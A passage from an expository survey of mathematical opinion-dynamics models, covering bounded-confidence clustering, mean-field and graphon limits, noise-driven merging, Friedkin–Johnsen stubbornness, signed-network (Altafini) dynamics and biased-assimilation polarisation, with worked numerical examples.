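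The tiny clusters consist of agents left behind by a contracting crowd. Suppose Δ = 1 + ε, with ε small. The agents beyond 1 can hear about half of the central crowd, which pulls them in at a constant rate, so the number still outside falls as ε e^(−t), while the crowd's width falls as e^(−t/2). Once this width is about ε, the agents still outside can no longer hear the crowd. By then e^(−t) is about ε², so the number left outside is about ε³. The numerical solutions show the same cubic growth.

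The tiny cluster between two large ones contains about one agent for every 7,000 in a large cluster. If each large cluster has 1,000 members, the equation gives about a seventh of an agent per gap, so most gaps will be empty.

### Where the spacing comes from

The small irregularity that grows fastest in an even population determines the spacing of clusters. Wang and colleagues use the transport equation to find it, as do Garnier, Papanicolaou and Yang (2015) in *Consensus Convergence with Stochastic Effects*. Both groups put the population on a ring so that it has no ends. When the density is even, every agent hears equally many others on either side, so nobody moves.

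Now add a slight ripple, with crests a distance ℓ apart. If ℓ is much longer than R, the density hardly changes within an agent's reach, so the net pull is weak. If ℓ is much shorter than R, an agent hears several crests on each side and their pulls nearly cancel. Ripples of intermediate length grow fastest. On a ring of length 1 with a sharp cut-off at R, the ripple's height grows at the rate

2R (sin q / q − cos q), where q = 2πR/ℓ.

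This rate first peaks at q = 2.74, where the crests are 2.29R apart. Some shorter ripples also grow, but Wang and colleagues disregard those with crests less than R apart, because clusters that close would interact and merge.

The result is near the 2.2R that Blondel and colleagues saw in simulations. It is larger than the average gap of 2R that *The 2R-Conjecture for the Hegselmann--Krause Model* proves for very dense populations. The ripple calculation holds only while the ripple is small, so it does not determine the final gaps.

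It does account for the row of small groups about 0.7R apart that Motsch and Tadmor saw when close neighbours pulled weakly. Garnier and colleagues find that the fastest-growing ripple in that example has the same spacing. Crests less than R apart do not guarantee consensus, however, because the small groups may merge into larger ones that end up too far apart to interact.

### How long the density is a good guide

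The *mean-field limit* is the equation that the density obeys as the number of interchangeable agents goes to infinity. In *Large-population limits of non-exchangeable particle systems*, Ayi and Pouradier Duteil (2024) bound the gap between a finite group and this density, measured as the average distance that agents would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Up to any time T, the gap is at most C(T) times its initial value. A larger sample of agents starts closer to the density, so for any fixed T a large enough group stays close to it.

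The factor C(T) can grow quickly with T, as the ring shows. The equation keeps an even density even forever. But N agents placed at random are slightly uneven, by a relative amount of order 1/√N, and this unevenness grows as e^(gt), where g is the growth rate of the fastest ripple. Clusters appear once it has grown by a factor of √N, which takes a time of about

ln N / (2g).

With R = 0.1, the fastest-growing ripple has four crests around the ring and g is about 0.21. A thousand agents form clusters after about 17 time units, and a million after about 33. Increasing the number of agents a thousandfold therefore only doubles the time for which the even density describes the group.

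The density also does not determine the outcome of each run. Lerman, Galstyan and Hogg, in *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems*, note that a macroscopic model gives the average over many runs, not the result of one. The difference is often small. They cite work on how ants divide up tasks, in which the average model matched the exact random model with as few as ten ants, and a robot study with good agreement for 16 to 24 robots. They warn that near a *phase transition*, a point where a small change in conditions switches the group from one kind of behaviour to another, runs can end far from the average.

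A density description misses some exact properties of finite groups. If agents meet in random pairs, always move to their midpoint and have no confidence limit, the variance in the density equation keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Krapivsky and Plakhov (2025), in *Finite-time consensus in a compromise process*, prove that a group of N agents reaches exact agreement in finitely many meetings if N is a power of two, such as 1,024, and otherwise does not, barring special starting values. After t meetings, each state is a weighted average of the starting states, and every weight is a whole number divided by 2^t. Exact agreement requires every weight to be 1/N, so N must divide a power of two. Four agents need at least four meetings to agree exactly, and take 44.5 on average.

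### Fixed links need a graphon

The density equation assumes that swapping any two agents makes no difference to how the others move. Fixed links between particular agents break this assumption. Suppose half of the agents start at 0 and half at 1, and the network consists of two equal groups with no links between them. If each group contains as many 0s as 1s, both groups agree on 1/2. If one group contains all the 0s and the other all the 1s, no agent moves. The starting density is the same in both cases, so no equation for the density alone can give both outcomes.

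To handle fixed links, the description must keep track of who each agent is. Give every agent a label ξ between 0 and 1, and draw the network as a square picture with N × N pixels, dark where two agents have a link. In some families of growing networks, this picture approaches a fixed image. That image is the *graphon* W(ξ, ζ), and the states then follow the *graph limit*,

∂x(t, ξ)/∂t = ∫ W(ξ, ζ) (x(t, ζ) − x(t, ξ)) dζ.

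Ayi and Pouradier Duteil describe a ring where each agent is linked to the nearest fifth of the population on each side, which is two neighbours per side with 10 agents and ten with 50. The pictures of the two networks show the same diagonal band, with finer steps for 50 agents. If agents average along these links, solving the graph limit shows that disagreement halves about every 7 time units, whatever the population size.

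Biccari, Ko and Zuazua (2019), in *Dynamics and Control for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, show that if weights depend only on the distance between states, both limits exist, and averaging the graph limit over the labels gives the transport equation.

They also show where the graph limit fails. Suppose the agents stand in a line and each is linked only to its neighbours, as in a standard method for computing how heat spreads along a rod. The dark pixels cover about 2/N of the picture, which shrinks to zero as N grows, so W is 0 everywhere and no agent moves in the limit equation. A real line of agents does move, but slowly. Biccari and colleagues calculate what is needed to bring the line to consensus by acting on a single agent. With an input of bounded size, the time needed grows as N², so ten times as many agents take a hundred times as long. If the time is fixed, the input has to grow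 exponentially with N. A graphon is therefore useful only when each agent is linked to a substantial share of the population. Ayi and Pouradier Duteil review more general limits for sparser networks.

*Behavior of Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics over Large Networks* (Xing, Bizyaeva and Johansson, 2026) gives a guarantee for networks drawn at random from a graphon. Its rule differs from plain averaging in that each state decays towards 0, a neutral opinion, while the agent's own state and those of its contacts push it away from 0 with a force that levels off as their total grows. The paper's example is a network of 200 agents drawn from a graphon W with two communities, one containing 90 per cent of the agents and the other 10 per cent. W is 0.1 between members of the large community, 0.5 within the small one and 0.2 across the two.

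They prove that, with probability at least 1 − N^(−r) for some positive r, the error of the graphon model stays below a chosen size ε up to a time of

C log(ε² N κ),

where κ scales how many links the network has and C does not depend on N. With κ = 1 and a permitted error of 0.1, the logarithm is 0.7 for 200 agents, 4.6 for 10,000 and 9.2 for a million. The guarantee therefore covers only a short time for the network of 200, and lengthens as slowly as the time to clustering on the ring. In their simulations, the error stayed small for longer than the theorem promises.

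The final states are easier to predict than the path to them. In this model, the agents all settle at 0 unless their attention to one another exceeds a threshold. Just above it, their final opinions are approximately proportional to the leading eigenfunction of the graphon, the analogue of a matrix's leading eigenvector. For the two communities, this eigenfunction is about 2.2 times as large in the small community as in the large one, so the small community's final opinions are about 2.2 times as strong.

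### Noise when everyone hears everyone

So far nothing has been random except the starting states and the choice of pairs. People may also change their minds for reasons unrelated to their neighbours, and sensors drift. The usual model adds an independent random disturbance to each agent:

dx_i = (m − x_i) dt + s dW_i.

Here m is the current mean and s is the strength of the noise. The term dW_i stands for a random walk in continuous time. Noise alone would give the agent's position a variance of s²t after time t.

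The agents no longer reach exact agreement. Averaging reduces the variance around the mean at the rate 2V and the noise adds to it at the rate s², so

dV/dt = −2V + s²,

and the variance settles at s²/2. (For N agents it is smaller by a factor of 1 − 1/N.) With s = 0.1, the agents form a cloud with a standard deviation of about 0.07, however far apart they start.

The mean now moves too, because the noise terms, unlike the pulls, do not cancel exactly. It follows a random walk with variance s²t/N. The mean typically takes N/2 time units to move as far as the cloud is wide, whatever the strength of the noise. That is 50 time units for 100 agents and 5,000 for 10,000.

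In the transport equation, noise adds a term that spreads the density out:

∂ρ/∂t + ∂(ρu)/∂x = (s²/2) ∂²ρ/∂x².

This is a *Fokker–Planck equation*. It gives the correct width of the cloud but keeps its centre fixed, because it describes infinitely many agents, whose mean doesn't move.

Pineda, Toral and Hernández-García (2010), in *Diffusing opinions in bounded confidence processes*, observed this wandering in a noisy version of the Deffuant–Weisbuch model. With some probability, an agent jumps to a random opinion near its current one instead of compromising with another agent. At a radius where one large cluster forms, the cluster wandered over the whole range of opinions with 100 agents, moved less with 1,000, and stayed close to the middle with 10,000. Their density equation agreed with their simulations at first and then diverged from them, but the agreement lasted longer for larger populations.

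### When noise destroys order

Under bounded confidence, a cluster holds together only if its members stay within reach of one another. Wang and colleagues study this on a ring of length 1, using the continuous-time rule above with a sharp cut-off at R and noise of strength s.

If the noise is weak, the agents in each cluster are roughly normally distributed. A cluster containing the whole population has a variance of about s²/2, as before. In a cluster of n agents, each agent is pulled with only a fraction n/N of the full strength, so the variance is about (s²/2)(N/n). Smaller clusters are therefore wider, and a cluster with a quarter of the agents has twice the standard deviation of one with all of them.

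Strong noise spreads the agents evenly around the ring. To find where order gives way, Wang and colleagues add the effect of noise to the growth rate of a ripple:

2R (sin q / q − cos q) − s²q² / (2R²).

Noise smooths out every ripple, and short ones fastest. For long ripples, q is small and sin q / q − cos q is approximately q²/3. The rate is then positive only if

s² < (4/3) R³.

Below this level, an evenly spread population always breaks up into clusters, while above it small ripples die out. The formula is accurate for small R, and for R = 0.1 it gives a critical noise strength of about 0.036. Doubling the radius raises the critical strength by a factor of 2.8.

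Noise below the critical level also widens the initial spacing between clusters. When s² is 30 per cent of its critical value, the fastest-growing ripple has crests about 3R apart instead of 2.29R, so fewer clusters form at first.

Clusters can exist even when an evenly spread population is stable against small ripples. According to an earlier result, clusters are unstable when s² exceeds 2(R + R²/√3)/π, which for R = 0.1 means a noise strength above about 0.26. Between 0.036 and 0.26, both states can be stable, and the starting positions can determine which one appears. In a run with 100 agents, R = 0.1 and s = 0.05, several clusters formed from a random start. When s was 0.5, agents that all started at the same point spread out over the whole ring.

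Bicego, Kalise and Pavliotis (2024), in *Computation and Control of Unstable Steady States for Mean Field Multiagent Systems*, describe the transition in bounded-confidence models as discontinuous, meaning the group changes from one kind of state to the other without passing through intermediate ones. Wang and colleagues found a sharp transition in their simulations only for small R. They measured order by the share of pairs within R of each other, which is 1 for a tight cluster and 2R for an evenly spread population. The evenly spread population therefore scores 0.2 at R = 0.1. At R = 0.5 both score 1, because every agent on the ring is then within R of every other.

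The density equation can have several steady states, but Bicego and colleagues note that a finite noisy group on a ring, with a smooth interaction, has only one long-run distribution. A finite group can therefore leave a state that is permanent in the density equation. Garnier and colleagues also report a small probability that even a single cluster eventually dissolves.

Nothing on the ring favours one place over another, so a cluster that wanders for long enough spends equal time everywhere. The single long-run distribution therefore has a flat average density, even though the agents may be tightly clustered at almost any moment. The cluster can be detected by measuring the distances between agents, but not by averaging their positions over time.

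### How weak noise merges clusters

Without noise, two clusters more than R apart never interact again. With weak noise, the centre of a cluster of n agents performs a random walk whose variance grows by s²/n per time unit. In one dimension, two random walkers are certain to come close eventually, so the clusters interact again and merge, until only one is left. Some noise can therefore produce a consensus that the same rule would not reach without it.

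Clusters can take a very long time to merge in large populations. Suppose two clusters of 50 agents are 0.2 apart, with R = 0.1 and s = 0.05. The variance of the distance between them grows by 0.0001 per time unit, so after about 100 time units the distance has typically changed by 0.1, enough to bring them within reach. Two clusters of 5,000 agents would need about 10,000 time units. In the limit of infinitely many agents, the centres don't move at all. An observer of a large population might therefore see several apparently permanent clusters, although the model would eventually produce one.

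Pineda and colleagues found that clusters merged when agents' random jumps were small compared with the whole range of opinions. When agents could jump up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the clusters stayed roughly where they were and their number did not fall. This is partly because such jumps often hit the ends of the scale, which limits how far a cluster can drift.

Large jumps could also make a group switch between patterns. With 1,000 agents and a radius of 0.28, the population formed two large clusters. With a radius of 0.35, it formed one large cluster and two small ones near the ends. At 0.316, the population switched back and forth between these two patterns within a single run. Averaging the opinion distribution over such a run would give a mixture of the two patterns that the group never shows.

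## How much disagreement remains when some agents hold on to their starting positions?

Plain averaging ends in agreement if one agent's influence reaches everyone and all agents keep some weight on themselves. Yet people still disagree about questions they have debated for centuries. In 1964 Robert Abelson, who proposed the continuous-time equation for opinions, wondered "what on earth one must assume" for a model to produce the opposed camps that studies of divided communities had found (quoted in Proskurnikov and Tempo).

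### Weaker pulls do not solve the puzzle

People who disagree strongly may influence each other less. Abelson's wider model allows for this by letting the pull between two agents depend on both their opinions, as long as it never reaches zero. He concluded that such a group still agrees whenever one agent's influence reaches everyone. Proskurnikov and Tempo point out that this is false in general but true if the pull varies continuously with the opinions. Opinions never leave their starting range, and a continuous pull that is positive throughout that range has a smallest positive value there, so it cannot fade to zero over time.

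Lasting disagreement needs something stronger, such as bounded confidence or a network with two closed groups. *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments* (2022) lists bounded confidence and negative influence between agents among the proposed explanations. *Opinion dynamics in social networks with stubborn agents* (2016) cites evidence that when groups fail to agree, the cause is usually stubborn individuals rather than a lack of contact.

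### An anchor at the starting state

An early answer came from Taylor, who added fixed sources, such as mass media, to Abelson's equation. Each source pulls agents towards an opinion that never changes, and this typically keeps the agents apart. In the 1990s Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen proposed a version in rounds, in which each agent's own starting opinion acts as its source:

x(t+1) = A W x(t) + (I − A) x(0).

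Here A is a diagonal matrix whose entry a_i is agent i's *openness*, a number between 0 and 1, and I is the identity matrix. At each step, agent i's new state gives weight a_i to its usual weighted average and weight 1 − a_i, its *stubbornness*, to its starting state. If every agent has openness 1, this is the DeGroot model. An agent with openness 0 is *fully stubborn* and never changes its state.

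Suppose two agents start at 0 and 1 and each gives weight 1/2 to both positions, so their average is 0.5. Openness is the weight each agent gives to this average, with the rest going to its starting position. With openness 0.5, the first agent moves to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the second to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. The average is still 0.5, so they stay there. With openness 0.9, they stop at 0.45 and 0.55.

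In general, a final state x* must reproduce itself, so x* = A W x* + (I − A) x(0). Solving for x* gives

x* = (I − A W)^(−1) (I − A) x(0).

Subtracting the equation for x* from the update rule shows that the difference from x* is multiplied by A W in every round, so it shrinks to zero if all eigenvalues of A W are smaller than 1 in absolute value. Proskurnikov and Tempo show that this holds exactly when every agent is either stubborn to some degree or influenced, directly or indirectly, by a stubborn agent. Any other agents follow plain averaging among themselves. When such agents exist, the whole group settles if and only if they do, according to the survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025).

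The formula can be interpreted as a random walk. A walker at agent i stops there with probability 1 − a_i and otherwise steps to agent j with probability W_ij. The weight of j's starting state in i's final state is the probability that a walker that starts at i stops at j. These probabilities sum to 1, so every final state is a weighted average of starting states.

### How much disagreement is left

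If all agents have the same openness a, the eigenvalues of W give the answer. Take a pattern of disagreement that one round of plain averaging multiplies by λ. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model a share c of this pattern survives, where c = aλc + (1 − a). Hence

c = (1 − a)/(1 − aλ).

The table applies this to the slowest-fading pattern on four networks from earlier sections:

| Network | λ | Left at openness 0.5 | Left at 0.9 | Left at 0.99 |
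|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, 100 agents | 0 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| Three-agent line | 0.5 | 67% | 18% | 2% |
| Two insular groups of 50 | 0.98 | 98% | 85% | 34% |
| Ring of 100 | 0.9987 | 99.9% | 99% | 88% |

The amount of disagreement left depends on how the stubbornness 1 − a compares with 1 − λ. If the two are equal and small, about half of the pattern of disagreement remains. When agents reach agreement slowly, 1 − λ is small, so even very slight stubbornness can preserve most of the disagreement.

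The same formula yields Abelson's two camps. In the two insular groups, differences between the groups have λ = 0.98 and differences within a group have λ = 0. Suppose one group starts evenly spread from 0 to 0.8 and the other from 0.2 to 1, so that they largely overlap. If openness is 0.9, the first group ends between about 0.375 and 0.455 and the second between about 0.545 and 0.625. The whole population ends closer together than it started, but with an empty gap in the middle.

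Proskurnikov and Tempo also describe the rule as a game. Each agent's penalty is a_i times its squared distance from its neighbours plus 1 − a_i times its squared distance from its starting opinion. Its update minimises this penalty while the others stay put. The final state is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent can reduce its own penalty by moving alone, but the total penalty could be lower. Two agents who start at 0 and 1, have openness 0.5 and give all their weight to each other settle at 1/3 and 2/3, with a total penalty of 0.222. At 0.4 and 0.6 the total would be 0.2. They stay too far apart because neither considers how moving closer would help the other.

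### Agents that never move

If only one agent is stubborn and its influence reaches everyone, the whole group converges to its starting opinion. Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2019), in *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent*, prove this under weaker assumptions than earlier work and extend it to a model in which opinions are random yes-or-no variables. The agent does not have to be fully stubborn. Suppose two agents each give weight 1/2 to both opinions, and one has openness 1 while the other has openness 0.99. They end in agreement on the second agent's starting opinion, because only the second agent keeps giving weight to where it started.

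However, convergence can be slow. This pair takes about 138 rounds to halve its distance from the final value. If one fully stubborn agent and 999 open ones all give everyone equal weight, halving the distance takes about 693 rounds.

*Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012) shows that when several agents are stubborn, each final opinion is a weighted average of the stubborn agents' starting opinions, and the starting opinions of fully open agents have no effect. Suppose five agents stand in a line, with fully stubborn agents at the ends holding 0 and 1, and each of the other three gives equal weight to its two neighbours. A middle agent's opinion stops changing only when it equals the mean of its neighbours' opinions, so opinions must rise in equal steps along the line, and the three settle at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. On a line of 101 agents each step is 0.01, so neighbours nearly agree even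 though the ends still hold 0 and 1. On a complete network with the same two stubborn agents, all the others settle at 0.5.

Engineers use the effect in *containment control*, where a few robots act as fixed leaders and the rest average positions. Proskurnikov and Tempo prove that the moving robots always end inside the convex hull of the leaders if and only if each moving robot responds to at least one leader, directly or through others.

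### Opinions that never settle

In these models every agent's opinion settles. Real opinions also fluctuate, and *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010) cites large shifts in voting within short periods. In its model, agents meet others one at a time, at random times. When a regular agent meets another agent, its opinion moves a fraction θ of the way towards the other's. Stubborn agents never change their opinions.

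In the simplest case, one regular agent meets two stubborn agents, with opinions fixed at 0 and 1, equally often. With θ = 1/2, each meeting moves its opinion halfway toward the stubborn agent's. After it meets the agent at 1, its opinion is in the upper half of the range, and after it meets the agent at 0, its opinion is in the lower half. The meeting before that determines which quarter the opinion is in, and so on, like the digits of a binary number chosen by coin flips. The opinion's probability distribution converges to the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, but the opinion itself never converges, because long runs of meetings with the same stubborn agent keep recurring and carry it arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1.

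For any θ, the agent's opinion has a long-run average of 1/2 and a variance of θ/(4(2 − θ)). The standard deviation is about 0.11 for an agent that moves a tenth of the way at each meeting (θ = 0.1) and about 0.29 for one that moves halfway (θ = 0.5). At θ = 2/3, the agent eventually stops holding opinions in the middle third of the range, because meeting the agent fixed at 0 leaves it below 1/3 and meeting the agent fixed at 1 leaves it above 2/3.

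Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this behaviour is general. When stubborn agents with different opinions influence the regular agents, the regular agents' opinions keep fluctuating and never reach consensus, but the distribution of those opinions converges. The long-run averages satisfy the same condition as the resting states above, in that each regular agent's average is a weighted mean of its neighbours' averages. In their example of a four-agent line with the ends fixed at 0 and 1, the two middle agents average 1/3 and 2/3 over time while their opinions keep moving between 0 and 1. An agent that copies whomever it meets can also average 1/3, by spending a third of its time at 1 and the rest at 0.

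In some large networks, a random walk's position becomes nearly independent of its starting point long before the walk is likely to meet a stubborn agent. The opinions of most regular agents in such networks have nearly the same average and variance, wherever the agents are in the network. This is not consensus, because their opinions at any one moment may be almost unrelated.

### A range that attracts opinions

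Opinions that never settle may still stay within a limited range. Chazelle and Karntikoon (2023), in *A Connectivity-Sensitive Approach to Consensus Dynamics*, use this idea to model the *Overton window*, the range of opinions that a society treats as viable. Sources with fixed opinions represent news outlets, influencers and campaign sites, and the other agents average over a network that changes every round. Chazelle and Karntikoon prove that all the other agents end up in the convex hull of the sources' opinions or arbitrarily close to it. With sources at 0.3 and 0.6, an agent that starts at 0.95 eventually moves into that range, or arbitrarily near it, and may then fluctuate there for ever.

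The proof tracks how much weight the agents' own starting opinions still have. After some rounds, each agent's opinion is a weighted average, with weight q on those starting opinions and 1 − q on the sources' opinions. The sources' part lies in the hull, so the agent's distance from the hull is at most proportional to q, which tends to zero as the rounds continue.

The theorem needs little regularity. Each link of some connected network appears in each round with probability at least p, and every positive weight is at least ρ. With n agents in all and opinions on d topics, the agents are within ε of the hull with probability at least 1 − δ after at most

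(1/(pδ)) × ((c/ρ) log(dn/ε))^(2(n−1))

rounds, where c is a constant. For ten agents the exponent is 18, and ρ in the proof is at most 1/20, so the bound is above 10²³ rounds. Favourable cases are far faster. If every agent always gives the sources at least a tenth of its weight, q is below 1 per cent after 44 rounds.

The hull depends only on the sources' positions, not on how much weight they get. An extreme channel with a tiny audience widens the window as much as a popular one would, although few opinions may ever come near its position. Because the sources' positions are fixed, the model can't explain how a window moves.

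### When the anchor fades or moves

Stubbornness is constant in the results so far. Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues (2024) let it fade to zero in *Friedkin-Johnsen Model With Diminishing Competition*. If it fades equally for all agents, they agree on the same value as under plain averaging, but the fading stubbornness limits how fast they get there. Two agents that give their own and each other's opinions equal weight, with stubbornness 1/t in round t, are still 0.01 apart after 100 rounds, whereas plain averaging would bring them together in one. If only one of the two is stubborn in this way, both converge to that agent's starting opinion instead of the midpoint.

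The anchor can also move between discussions. In a *concatenated* model, the final opinions from one discussion become the starting opinions and anchors for the next. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) includes this version in its study of how accurate groups are. The two agents with openness 0.5 still disagree after every discussion, but each discussion halves the gap, so after ten it is about 0.001. Researchers have applied such models to the United Nations negotiations that led to the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change.

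Wang, Swartling Sennhed and colleagues (2026), in *Intransigence or compromise*, add a vote after each discussion, and its result is the median opinion. Agents further from the median than a fixed tolerance are fully stubborn in the next discussion, while the others compromise. In the paper's example, five agents weight everyone equally and have stubbornness 0.1 when they compromise. One agent starts with opinion 1 and the other four with opinion 0. Without votes, they eventually agree on the mean, 0.2.

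With votes and a tolerance of 0.5, the dissenter is too far from the median to compromise, so it stays at 1 while the other four move to 0.643. It is then 0.357 from the median and starts to compromise. The mean is now 5/7, or about 0.71, and the group agrees on that value. By refusing to move once, the dissenter has raised its share of the outcome from 1/5 to 5/7. This effect depends on the assumption that a losing minority refuses to compromise while the majority stays willing to.

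Opinions provably converge whenever everyone's influence reaches everyone else, and the group agrees if the tolerance is at least half the starting spread. With a smaller tolerance, the group may not agree. For example, if half the agents start at 0 and half at 1, the median is 0.5, and nobody ever moves if the tolerance is below 0.5.

### Stubbornness as an input

The basic model assumes fixed weights, openness and anchors. Friedkin and Johnsen interpret the anchor as the lasting effect of whatever shaped opinions before the discussion, but the model does not represent those earlier influences. The model's main weakness is that the modeller sets each agent's stubbornness by hand or fits it to the data.

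Suppose two agents start at 0 and 1, give equal weight to their own and each other's opinions, and end at 0.3 and 0.4. Openness of 0.857 for the first and 0.923 for the second reproduces this exactly. Other openness values can reproduce any final pair between 0 and 1 in which the first agent stays below the second, so a perfect fit is no evidence for the model. In a larger group with known weights, some openness fits agent i whenever its final opinion lies between its starting opinion and the weighted average of its neighbours' final opinions, so only an agent that ends outside that range contradicts the model. *Robust Opinion Maximization* (2026) gives a related method for calculating stubbornness levels that produce a chosen distribution of influence on a given network.

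The weights are usually unknown too, which makes the problem harder. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) deals with recovering them from data. Final opinions of 0.25 and 0.75, for example, fit both openness 0.5 with equal weights and openness 1/3 with no weight on oneself. Opinions recorded during the discussion would separate these two explanations, because after one round the first agent is at 0.25 in one case and 0.33 in the other. Friedkin and Johnsen often require an agent's stubbornness to equal its weight on itself, which rules out the second explanation and leaves fewer numbers to adjust. The fits to small laboratory groups that a later section describes are therefore more informative when they use this condition.

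Another approach is to test whether the model could have produced a given record. Xing, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations*, do this for data that show only whether each opinion is above or below a threshold in each round. Because stubbornness and starting opinions can combine in infinitely many ways, they check a finite set of models whose behaviour stays close to that of the full range. If no model in the finite set matches the record to within a small error, they reject the full range.

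## What if agents move away from some neighbours, or take a median instead of a mean?

The proofs of agreement in earlier sections assume that no agent gives another a negative weight and that every new state is a mean. Stubbornness and confidence limits satisfy both assumptions, so they can preserve disagreement but cannot widen the gap between a group's extremes. Changing either assumption allows new outcomes, even on well-connected networks.

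### Moving towards the opposite of an enemy's view

In 2013 the control theorist Claudio Altafini proposed a rule for networks with both friendly and hostile links. An agent moves towards the state of a friendly neighbour and towards the opposite of a hostile neighbour's state:

dx_i/dt = Σ_j |a_ij| (s_ij x_j − x_i),

where s_ij is 1 for a friendly link and −1 for a hostile one. States can now be negative. Zero stands for a neutral view, and the sign shows which side an agent is on.

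Suppose two agents are hostile to each other at rate 1 and start at 0.8 and 0.2. The first moves towards −0.2 and the second towards −0.8, both with initial velocity −1. Their sum shrinks as e^(−2t) and their gap stays at 0.6, so they end at 0.3 and −0.3. The agent that starts at 0.8 moves in the other's direction throughout, even though the two are hostile.

The outcome also depends on which value counts as zero. If the neutral view is 0.5, the same two agents start at +0.3 and −0.3 relative to it and never move. Plain averaging needs no choice of zero, because adding a constant to every state only shifts the run. Altafini's rule is therefore better suited to a stance for or against something than to an estimate of a temperature.

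### Two camps or none

Shi, Altafini and Baras (2017), in *Dynamics over Signed Networks*, call a network *structurally balanced* if its agents form two camps, with only friendly links inside each camp and only hostile links between them. The idea comes from the social psychology of the 1940s. Harary proved that a network is balanced if and only if no loop contains an odd number of hostile links. If every pair of agents is linked, it is enough to check that each triangle consists of three friends or of two friends with a common enemy.

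A balanced network becomes an ordinary one if we record the states of the second camp with their signs reversed. The sign change cancels the reversal between enemies, so every agent's recorded state moves towards its neighbours' recorded states, which is plain averaging. The recorded states converge to one value c, so the first camp ends at c and the second at −c. If the links have equal strength in both directions, c is the sum of the first camp's starting states minus the sum of the second's, divided by the number of agents. For example, two friends who start at 0.9 and 0.3, with a common enemy at 0.3, end at 0.3, and the enemy ends at −0.3.

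If the network is unbalanced and everyone's influence reaches everyone, all states go to zero. Shi and colleagues prove this by looking at the final states. The state with the largest absolute value is a weighted average of that agent's friends' states and the opposites of its enemies' states, which is possible only if all its neighbours' states have the same absolute value. The same must hold for their neighbours, and so on through the network. If this common value were not zero, the positive and negative agents would form two camps that make the network balanced, contradicting the assumption that it is unbalanced.

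Three mutual enemies therefore all become neutral, so they end in complete agreement. Becoming neutral can take a long time, however. Suppose 100 agents are divided into two camps of 50, and every pair has a link of rate 1/100. The links are friendly within each camp and hostile between the camps, except for one friendly link between them. The camps settle into opposing states within a few time units, but those states then take about 1,800 time units to halve.

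The two outcomes do not cover networks where some agents have no influence on the rest. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2018) adds a third agent that is friendly to both enemies but does not influence either of them. The network is unbalanced, yet the two enemies still end at 0.3 and −0.3. If the third agent responds to the first three times as strongly as to the second, it settles at 0.15.

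### Plain repulsion

In a simpler form of hostility, an agent moves directly away from its enemy. Two such agents starting at 0.8 and 0.2 keep their mean of 0.5, while their gap grows as 0.6e^(2t), reaching 1 after about 0.26 time units and 242 after three. This rule does not need the opinion scale to have a zero, but the gap eventually exceeds the length of any bounded scale. A modeller who wants to keep opinions between 0 and 1 has to stop the agents at those limits, which then determine where the agents finish.

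Repulsion and Altafini's rule can lead the same group to different outcomes. Suppose agent 2 is a friend of agents 1 and 3, who are enemies. The friendly links have rate 1 and the hostile link has rate b. Under repulsion, the friendly links shrink the gap between the enemies at relative rate 1, and the hostile link widens it at relative rate 2b. If b is below 1/2, all three agents agree on the mean of their starting states. If b is above 1/2, the enemies move apart forever unless they started at the same state. Under Altafini's rule, the triangle is unbalanced because it has one hostile link, so all three agents end at zero whatever the value of b.

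Shi and colleagues prove that the threshold is general for two-way links. If the friendly links alone connect the network, the group reaches the exact mean when repulsion is below a critical strength, and the states grow without limit from almost every start when it is above. If the friendly links do not connect the network, even the weakest repulsion drives the states apart. When pairs meet at random, if the gap between even one pair of agents grows without limit, so does the gap between every other pair.

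Altafini's rule explains how a connected group can stay split into two camps without anyone being stubborn, but only if the camps' opinions are equal in size and opposite in sign. Repulsion explains how a disagreement can grow, though nothing in the rule stops the growth. Both rules assume that people react against those they dislike, which experiments have not clearly confirmed, as a later section describes.

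### Polarising without negative weights

Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, wanted a model in which disagreement increases, not just persists. They measure disagreement by squaring the difference between the opinions of each pair of linked agents, weighting it by the strength of the link, and summing over all links. They prove that plain averaging never raises this sum when links have the same strength in both directions, however insular the groups are and even if some agents never change their opinions.

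This result depends on counting only linked pairs. Suppose two linked hubs, one at 1 and the other at 0, each have 50 followers at 0.5. Every agent gives equal weight to itself and each of its contacts. After one round, the first hub's followers are at 0.75 and the second's are at 0.25. The sum over linked pairs has fallen, but the sum over all pairs has risen from 51 to about 640. The rise is temporary, since the whole group still agrees in the end.

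Their model uses *biased assimilation*, the tendency to accept evidence that confirms one's view and to question evidence that doesn't. An opinion x between 0 and 1 is the agent's degree of support for one side. If an agent gives no weight to its own state directly, the rule is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = (old odds)^b × s/(1 − s),

where the odds are x/(1 − x), s is the average opinion of the agent's neighbours and b is the agent's bias. With b = 0 this is plain averaging. Suppose an agent is at 0.8, so its odds are 4, and its neighbours average 0.5. If b is 2, its odds become 16 and it moves to 0.94. An agent at 0.2 with the same neighbours moves to 0.06. Both have heard perfectly mixed opinions and become more extreme.

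The survey *Opinion Dynamics* treats bias as a different mechanism from bounded confidence. A biased agent still listens to all its neighbours, but gives less weight to support for the other side.

Dandekar and colleagues then consider two equal groups, in which each agent has h times as many contacts in its own group as in the other. One group starts at some x above 0.5 and the other at 1 − x. The outcome depends on b:

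- If b is at least 1, the groups go to 1 and 0.
- If b is between 2/(h + 1) and 1, they settle at two different values on either side of 0.5.
- If b is below 2/(h + 1), both go to 0.5.

The lower threshold is the value of b above which two groups near 0.5 move apart. If the groups are at 0.5 + ε and 0.5 − ε, an agent in the first group has neighbours who average 0.5 + ε(h − 1)/(h + 1). One round multiplies ε by about b + (h − 1)/(h + 1), which is above 1 exactly when b is above 2/(h + 1). For h = 3 the threshold is 0.5. Groups that start at 0.7 and 0.3 agree on 0.5 if b is 0.4, settle at about 0.97 and 0.03 if b is 0.7, and go to 1 and 0 if b is 1.

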